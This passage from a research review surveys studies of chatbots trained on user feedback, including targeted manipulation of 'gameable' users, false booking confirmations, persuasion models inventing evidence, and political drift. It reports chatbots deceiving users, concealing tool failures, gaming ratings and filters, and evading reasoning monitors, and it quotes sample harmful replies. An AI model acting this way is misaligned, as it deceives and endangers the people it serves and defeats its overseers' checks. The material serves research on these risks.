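1. The chatbot has thousands of conversations with simulated users, each with only one or two replies from the chatbot. They start from a stock of about 128,000 situations that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
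3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They discard the rest.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
5. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The fourth step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method introduced in *KTO* (2024). KTO can learn from single answers labelled good or bad, such as by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it does not need pairs of answers. In the paper's experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that use pairs.

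The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory, which *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) summarises, holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth. KTO applies the same idea to answers, with a fixed copy of the model as the reference. *MR-Align* (2025) gives the score of an answer as:

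score = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the reference model)

An answer's score is about 0.7 if training has made it twice as likely, and about −0.7 if training has made it half as likely. KTO compares this score with a baseline, which reflects how far the model has moved from the reference overall. It pushes the scores of thumbs-up answers above the baseline and those of thumbs-down answers below it.

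Williams and colleagues think the choice of KTO matters little, because the underlying problem is that users sometimes approve of bad answers. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

The researchers first assumed that every user would reward the harmful behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | Before training | After training |
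|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Discouraged the urge | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Admitted a technical problem | Invented a booking or changed the subject |
| Advice on risky actions | Being in a good mood after taking the risk | Mostly cautious, with some bad advice | Left out the dangers, so many more users took the risk |
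| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Already agreed often | Endorsed even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. On the worst topics in therapy-style conversations, the share of harmful replies to susceptible users rose to about 100%. The same pattern appeared in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

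In the therapy-talk setting, the simulated users already wanted to do something harmful and hoped for permission. One was a chef who thought heroin would help him cook for a food critic, and the trained chatbot called a small dose a great idea. In the risky-advice setting, users were undecided. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a little break. The patient skipped the dose, reported feeling wonderful and was then easier to please. The chatbot raised its ratings by changing what the user did, which is a small example of the auto-induced distributional shift described earlier.

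Some of this behaviour also carried over between settings. A chatbot trained only on risky advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it in that setting.

### A booking that never happened

In one conversation, a user wants a table for two at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The chatbot sends a request to the reservation system, which returns an error and a warning not to give false information. The user sees neither the request nor the error. The trained chatbot then tells the user that it has booked the table.

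Suppose an honest report of the error scores 4 out of 10 and a false confirmation scores 9. At first, the chatbot produces false confirmations only occasionally and by chance. But these conversations rank near the top and get a thumbs-up, so similar ones become more common in the next round. The couple will find out when they arrive at the restaurant, but by then their approval is already in the training data. If the company asked for a rating after the dinner instead, the false confirmation would score very low.

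The chatbot also learned two less obvious tactics. It sometimes cast doubt on the user's plans, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details.

This setting requires no unusual users, since almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a table is booked. But the simulated booking tool failed every time, so an honest chatbot could never deliver good news. The chatbot was also told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, although it was forbidden to invent ticket information. A real booking service would have fewer failures for a chatbot to hide, and it could automatically check each confirmation against its records. Lies would be harder to catch on tasks that leave no such record.

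### When 2% of users reward harm

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. "Gameable" users rated the chatbot highly when it approved of their harmful plans, and the others rated it highly when it discouraged them. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, similar to what the memory feature in a commercial product stores. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

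Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers illustrated this with two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and his wife. One profile described him as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot offered the independent Mateo help with the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell more often.

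Training on paid annotators' ratings is less likely to produce such targeting, because the chatbot usually has no information about the annotator. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll warned that any memory of a particular user lets a model exploit that person's weaknesses.

An average hides this kind of harm in two ways. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful before training. Afterwards, 90% of its replies to susceptible users are harmful, and the rate for everyone else is still 1%. The overall rate is then:

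0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%

That looks like a small increase, but in a million conversations, the number of harmful replies to susceptible users would rise from 200 to 18,000. If susceptible users' average rating of the model rose from 3 to 9 while everyone else's stayed at 7, the overall average would rise from 6.92 to 7.04. A company comparing the two versions in an A/B test could conclude that the new one was slightly better.

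A standard test can miss the harmful replies entirely because its prompts lack the clues that trigger them. The conference version of the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), reports scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language (lower is better).

| Chatbot | Sycophancy on quiz questions | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
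|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users and the one that had learned to lie about bookings both scored about the same as the original. In comments on a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers guessed that adding the gameable users' profiles to the test prompts would reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. They thought a company could afford to run such tests on every user's stored memory, though these would probably miss some of the harm.

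### How easily a chatbot can identify susceptible users

The profiles made the two groups easy to tell apart. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made the clues less direct. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to use favourite colours as the signal faster than it had learned from the original profiles. It also learned from differences in users' first messages, without any profile. When those differences were very subtle or absent, it needed a second exchange to separate the groups and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

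These follow-up experiments used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes targeting easier. If a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else, it raises expected approval only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. With equal groups, even a weak clue is enough. When 2% of users are gameable, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The profiles in the main experiment were that informative. A favourite colour or a single message from a real person rarely would be, but months of stored conversations might be.

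According to the blog post, the number of gameable users may matter more than their share, since a model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. At a service with 500 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. The selection step could also overrepresent a small group. If all conversations with 2% of users ranked in the top sixteenth, they would make up almost a third of the thumbs-up examples.

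### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of paired answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, and labelled the better answer in each pair good and the other bad. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but had little effect in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

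But the safety data did improve the test scores. The therapy chatbot's sycophancy score on quiz questions fell to 0.06, less than half the original model's, even though the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour. A company that relied on these scores would have thought the problem was solved. The safety data and the tests both used general prompts, so the chatbot could do well on the tests without changing how it treated users who wanted approval for a harmful plan.

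### Filtering with a judge model

The other approach was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the benefits of the better versions did not add up when they were combined.

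In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The blog post attributes this to extrapolation from milder examples. Suppose the judge removes everything that scores above 2 on the harm scale. A remaining reply that sympathises with the urge to gamble may score 2 for harm and please the user more than a firm warning that scores 1. Training on many such comparisons favours more and more sympathy, and the remaining data contain no example of where to stop. In therapy talk, the judge was eventually rejecting almost 100% of the conversations, so a company that tracked the rejection rate would at least get a clear warning.

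The judge often failed to recognise the harm in booking help and risky advice. The booking judge could see the failed requests, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. With this filter, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and instead talked users out of making them. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed. This does less immediate damage than a false confirmation, but the user may never discover it. Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place.

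Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, to write out its reasons before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the chatbot recommended methamphetamine in 19 of 20 answers even though, according to the user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this person. A monitor looking for openly stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot "intended" to manipulate anyone.

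### The objection that the users were not real

The experiments cannot show how often real people reward harmful answers, because the researchers wrote those preferences into the simulation. They told the rating model that gameable users wanted approval for harmful plans and that booking customers disliked errors. In the risky-advice setting, the harmful action always led to a pleasant experience. A real patient who skipped a dose might feel no different, or become ill and blame the chatbot.

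User approval was also the only reward in the main experiments. Meta and OpenAI combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which should make extreme behaviour less likely. The tests with added safety data only partly address this difference, because a safety reward can score replies to the same users who reward harm.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation were unrealistic, but reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings. They add that the 2% result requires only a small minority of users to give harmful feedback. They expect such a minority because some people like having their views confirmed, rate an answer before its consequences appear, cannot see what the chatbot did, or deliberately reward bad behaviour. The conference version is more cautious than the first and explicitly limits its main findings to the simulated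 settings.

The reply is convincing for therapy talk, where the researchers tested a small minority of susceptible users. It is weaker for risky advice, where they ran no such test and where the chatbot would also have to predict who would enjoy the risk. For booking help, the constant failures matter, but the share of susceptible users hardly does.

Later research gives more reason for caution about simulated users. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in 1,000 simulated scenarios, acknowledges that language models may not reproduce real people's irrationality or resistance to manipulation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examines the same problem using real conversations from WildChat. Real users' complaints could stop a harmful behavior early if they object more often than simulated users do, but if they are more trusting, the simulation understates the danger.

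Running the full experiment on real people would be expensive and, with topics such as drug use, hard to justify ethically. As partial support, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai, whose engagement experiments are described earlier. These few cases can't establish that optimising for feedback caused the chatbots' behaviour.

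### Evidence since 2024

The GPT-4o episode supported part of the warning, but people noticed that change quickly because it affected users in general. Harm aimed at 2% of users would produce fewer complaints, and others might be less inclined to believe the people who complained. Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave potentially harmful Claude conversations more thumbs-up than average, which supports another part of the warning, but they did not test whether training on those ratings would produce targeting.

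*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) replaced simulated users with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and measured the model's manipulative behaviour and changes in what participants believed and did. Such experiments can show whether a finished model manipulates people, but they do not test the feedback loop, because the model is not trained on participants' reactions.

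In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeated a training loop with newer models and found a different problem. Their method was similar to that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but their simulated users were friendly and accepted refusals. They trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests, which it initially refused or answered safely. One simulated user praised its "clear and firm response".

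Repeated training nevertheless made the model less safe. On a separate test of 440 harmful requests, its compliance rate rose from 31% to as much as 64%. When the fixed comment "Excellent" replaced the simulated user, the rate rose to 97%. These increases were measured at the training stage where the model scored worst across two safety tests, so they are worst cases rather than typical results. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, and the safety problem was more severe in larger models.

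No user in this experiment rewarded harm, so the model was not learning to please a susceptible minority. Removing such users from the data, as someone suggested after Carroll's talk, would not have prevented the problem. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause it, which is reassuring for companies that train on everyday conversations. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found other harmless prompts that did, by calculating how training on each one would affect the model's answers to harmful requests. They suggest that developers could use the same calculation to remove risky prompts before training.

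## Models trained to win sales, votes and engagement

Williams and colleagues studied approval-seeking in private chats, where the person who rated a harmful reply was usually the person it harmed. But adverts, campaign statements and social media posts reach many people who never rate them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The more successful models usually also produced more misleading or inflammatory text. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

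### Three simulated markets

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model received a real source text and wrote one paragraph to promote it.

| Task | Source text | What the audience chose | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Amazon description of an electronic product | A product to buy | Selling that is probably unfair or deceptive |
| Elections | Biography of a candidate for the US Congress | A candidate to vote for | Populist language; numbers missing from the source |
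| Social media | CNN or Daily Mail article | A post to like | Numbers missing from the source; encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts |

Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience using 20 short character biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. As each character, the model read two texts based on the same source, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the texts. Both campaign statements described the same candidate, so "vote share" measured which wording the audience preferred, not party loyalty.

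El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning, which resembles the rejection sampling in Meta's CharacterFlywheel, trains the model to imitate the text most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the 20 characters thought. If several shoppers write that a pitch should have mentioned the material of a watch case, the model learns from that comment as well as from the winning pitch. Each model went through the training texts once, so the experiment covers a single round of the training loop.

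### Large percentages and small rates

According to the paper's abstract, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The gains and the costs are on different scales. A gain of 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of comparisons with its untrained version, 7.5 points more than a tie. The costs are relative changes, which can be large when the starting rate is low. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's social media posts contained a number missing from the source. After training with text feedback, 4.79% did:

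(4.79 − 1.66) / 1.66 = 1.886, an increase of 188.6%

In 1,024 posts, that is a rise from about 17 to 49.

Only the social media figures in the abstract come from the same model and training method. For sales and elections, the abstract combines the gain from one trained model with the harm from another. The table gives gain and harm figures for the same model and method.

| Task and behaviour | Model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
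|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% |
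| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase came from the other run.

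### Where the trade-off was weak or absent

Two results don't fit the idea that models succeed by being dishonest. Qwen's sales barely improved with either method, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by 57% with one and 40% with the other. Llama's social media posts won more likes while disinformation fell.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education level, income and type of area instead of biographies. Averaged over both models and methods, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The best evidence on sales comes from this version. Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of comparisons, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. The rate was higher in every run after training than in any run before it.

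The audience's taste may not be the only cause of the jump in Qwen's social media disinformation. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double how common a trait is among the training examples, even if posts with the trait always win, but Qwen's disinformation rate grew by a factor of 2.4 with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9 with text feedback. The training may also have made the model less careful with its source in general. A run trained on randomly chosen posts would help settle this, but El and Zou do not report one.

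In all these comparisons, a trained model faced its untrained version. If every seller trained in the same way, each would again win about half the sales, but any extra misleading claims would remain. El and Zou warn of this "race to the bottom" but did not simulate it, since that would require rivals who keep retraining against each other.

### How El and Zou detected deception

GPT-4o checked each text by answering a question about it. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained any number that was not in the source. One trained model, writing about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, raised the death toll from 78 to 80, and the test correctly counts this as disinformation. But it also counts true figures that the model adds from outside the source, and it misses every false claim without a number. The populism test checks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is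 broken", which are a matter of style and may be sincere. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express real public feeling, but count it as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people.

The misrepresentation test is the broadest because it covers any pitch that would probably break US consumer protection law. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

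Human annotators checked 20 examples for each measure. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four of the measures, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. This suggests that GPT-4o judges clear cases fairly well, but half the examples in each set were positive, whereas misrepresentation occurs in only 1% to 4% of real pitches. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, checking ten negative examples would probably not reveal it. That error rate would still produce more false alarms than the nine or so pitches that GPT-4o flagged for the untrained Qwen.

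In a separate test covering 49 products, 38 people chose which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They preferred descriptions from the text-feedback version of Llama to those from the original in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. The calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, so it overstates the certainty of this result. The test supports the sales gain, but it did not examine whether people noticed false claims.

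The simulated audience could not look anything up, so an invented detail carried little risk. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have outside knowledge, might punish fabrication and so reduce the problem. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but allowed the other two.

### Training for persuasion

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning. The model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It is supposed to use only evidence from a fixed list, which makes fabrications easier to identify. The reward is mainly the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

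Against a sceptical juror, 100 steps of training raised this increase from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model invented evidence in almost all trials after training against the sceptical juror and in 73% after training against a neutral one, so the harder audience led to more invention. The trained models also invented more in simulated house sales and nutrition advice, which they had not trained on.

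Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Models taught to recognise invented evidence did so almost perfectly, but their behaviour barely changed. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of manipulative tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but it also limited the gain in persuasiveness. The juror's shift in belief grew by about 27% for the smaller model, compared with 75% in the original run. The penalty counts each type of tactic only once per trial, so a model that has invented one piece of evidence can invent more without losing further reward. This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortions of fact.

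Real people may respond differently from a simulated juror. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 British adults. In one experiment, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. For two Llama models, this increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

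But telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Across the experiments, chatbots persuaded people mainly by making more factual claims, and those that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the errors were more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. If so, a company could remove many of its chatbot's false claims without making it much less persuasive, which is more hopeful than the result with the simulated juror.

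They also trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations, a method close to rejection fine-tuning. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion, roughly the reverse of what El and Zou usually found. However, these experiments tested conversations, and people may respond differently to a short post or advert.

### Adverts trained on real clicks

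*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model Meta has deployed to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers had long tested several human-written texts for the same advert, which gave Meta about 7 million pairs of adverts that differed only in the main text. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as the better one. A reward model trained on these pairs predicted the better text only 57% of the time. Meta then used RL to train a small Llama 2 model to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty and a length penalty.

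From 16 February to 25 April 2024, an A/B test randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained only to imitate selected adverts. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts. Because Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, some of the gain may have come from having more texts to choose from.

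Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of adverts, but not accuracy, so their test cannot show whether AdLlama made more false claims. They saw reward hacking during training, when the text became irrelevant or repetitive after too many steps, and used a second reward model and a small human check to choose an earlier version. Advertisers must also select each text before it runs, so someone who knows the product can reject an invented feature, although an advertiser who wants the clicks may keep it.

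Customers also click on an advert before they have seen the product, just as the rating came before the dinner in the booking example. AdLlama was trained in a single round on old adverts that people had written. Jiang and colleagues propose training later versions on the results of AI-written adverts, which would create a feedback loop.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* traces such work back to 2019. Some newer systems reward more than clicks. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model at the Chinese search company Baidu that rewards predicted conversions (such as purchases), varied wording and several kinds of quality. In a live test, it raised conversions per view by 9.2% over an older model. About 94% of its texts passed an automated compliance check, up from 73%.

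The Baidu team also added the rewards one at a time in offline training. "Semantic quality" in the table covers correctness, relevance and compliance.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversion rate | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Also conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Also varied wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Also semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties applied to individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

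Rewarding conversions without also rewarding semantic quality made the texts worse, as expected from El and Zou's argument. Adding the quality reward reversed the damage but eliminated much of the predicted gain in conversions. Automated models produced these scores, not customers or fact-checkers. Still, the company could see the trade-off in its own data and chose to give up some predicted sales.

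### Drift without retraining

A model's posts can also get worse without any change to its weights. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. The prompt contains the model's earlier posts and the reactions to them, and the model revises its next post to do better. According to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Pan's team had GPT-4 revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this because no training takes place, and a test of single answers before release could miss the change.

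Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with four models. Toxicity tended to rise over successive revisions in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with the largest Llama 3.1 model. Chance would give about 50%, so the effect was weak for GPT-3.5. When the models first wrote their own safety rules and then selected among several revised tweets, toxicity tended to rise in 37% of GPT-4's runs. GPT-3.5 supplied the engagement scores, so these results do not show that human readers reward toxicity.

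*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on a social network of AI agents, 80% of accounts that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while 20% got far more on the toxic ones. An agent that adjusted to its own audience would usually have little incentive to become toxic, but would sometimes have a strong one.

### AI-generated feeds

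Generated videos now reach large audiences. Meta has a feed devoted to them called Vibes, which Dorn (2025) reviewed in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*. The video-editing company Kapwing examined 10,742 videos that TikTok showed to new accounts and classed 59% as AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*).

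These figures measure how common such videos are, not whether the models that made them were trained on engagement. No platform is publicly known to train its video generator on viewing time. Without such training, the feedback loop depends on creators, who can make more of whatever gets views.

Platforms can weaken the loop by changing what their feeds promote. In August 2026, Snapchat said its Spotlight feed would favour human-made videos and downgrade those made wholly by AI, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI slop*. This rule concerns who made a video, not whether it is accurate, and creators may be able to avoid it by adding a little footage of their own. Platforms also have mixed incentives. They encourage people to use AI tools even as they try to limit the results, as Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*

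## Political sorting and models that learn from different audiences

El and Zou's models all competed for the same simulated audience. In practice, companies may attract different kinds of users, and a model that trains on its own users' reactions will move towards their tastes. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, examine what could happen when those tastes are political. They call the process a centrifugal alignment spiral, and it requires three conditions:

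1. People with different politics choose different models.
2. Each model learns from its own audience, and the effect extends beyond the questions that users reacted to.
3. Users notice the resulting differences and take them into account when they next choose a model.

Any of these conditions could fail. People may choose a chatbot for its price or quality, and a company may balance the feedback before training on it. Törnberg and colleagues have experimental evidence for the first two conditions, but they examine the third only in a simulation.

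### Who chooses which model

The evidence on choice comes from an earlier experiment by members of the same team, with 1,884 participants in the United States. Participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Some saw brand names and others neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one, so paying for accuracy did not remove it.

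In 71% of cases, participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among the four. Törnberg and colleagues' figures for each group imply a return rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names, so brand loyalty explains only part of the habit.

A product's reputation may matter more to users than its answers. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of models released by late summer 2025. Americans in the study judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions to be the most left-wing. Republicans who chose that version of Grok for its politics would have been responding to its image. The post adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want a sycophantic AI that kept them in an echo chamber. But *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred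 chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed.

There is also evidence that people turn to AI to avoid partisan sources. In a paid fact-checking experiment with 284 people, *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* found that participants preferred an AI source even to a human source from their own side. This preference may change if chatbots become associated with political parties.

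For now, the chatbots with the clearest partisan following have relatively few users. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, 8% use Grok and 6% use Claude. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% had used any chatbot for information about the 2026 elections. Reactions to political answers are therefore probably a small part of the feedback any company collects.

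### Training two copies on opposite audiences

To test the second condition, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated audiences. One audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other was the reverse. The questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that also records how members of each party answered. Training ran as follows:

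1. The original model writes eight answers to a survey question, each selecting one of the listed options.
2. Software draws a synthetic user from the audience. For the first copy, nine in ten of these users are Democrats.
3. The synthetic user prefers the answer with the most support in their party and rejects the one with the least.
4. Direct preference optimisation, which Meta also used for its character chatbots, makes the preferred answer more likely.

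There were 500 questions and 50 synthetic users for each question, so a copy could learn from up to 25,000 pairs. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly and counted how often the copies chose different answers.

| Model | Different answers after stronger training | Different answers after lighter training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
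| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

The figures for stronger training are averages of five runs. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats. Lighter training made one pass through the data instead of two and used a third of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The copies then differed on only five or six of the 160 questions.

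The synthetic users exaggerate political differences. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour option A over option B. In a real audience that is 90% Democratic, 58% of people would favour A (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%), and in one that is 90% Republican, 42% would. But every synthetic Democrat favours A and every synthetic Republican favours B, so 90% of the feedback to one copy favours A, compared with 10% for the other. The gap between the audiences grows from 16 points to 80. Törnberg and colleagues chose this strong contrast to make any effect visible and do not present it as an estimate of current sorting.

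### Topics left out of the training

A model that learned only to repeat its audience's views on the training questions would be a minor concern, so the researchers ran a stricter test. For each of four broad subjects, such as foreign policy, they trained the two copies on all the other questions and then tested them on the missing subject.

The Qwen copies still chose different answers on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with a differently worded prompt. They also kept between two thirds and just over four fifths of the political gap. This gap is the difference between the two copies in how much more popular their answers are among Democrats than among Republicans. Mistral's political shift carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies also differed, but the direction of the difference varied with the subject and the prompt. Some of these tests were very small,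 and the foreign policy test had only eight questions.

Tam (2026) offers a possible explanation in *The Neutral Mask*. Tam compared a Llama model's internal representations before and after training on human feedback and found that their partisan structure remained intact even though the model behaved more neutrally. If a model has learned from its pretraining text that people's views on taxes and immigration tend to go together, feedback on one could shift its position on the other. Törnberg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

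### More feedback and pooled feedback

The team varied the amount of feedback using a smaller Qwen model. With 10, 20 and 50 synthetic users per question, the copies differed on 20.6%, 26.9% and 32.9% of new questions. They then kept 20 users per question and replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Different answers |
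|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run. Both experiments included the set-up with 20 users and no pooling, which gave 26.9% in one and 31.9% in the other. Only the random seed differed, so chance alone can move a result by five points. That casts some doubt on the increase between 20 and 50 users, but the effect of pooling is much too large to be explained by the seed.

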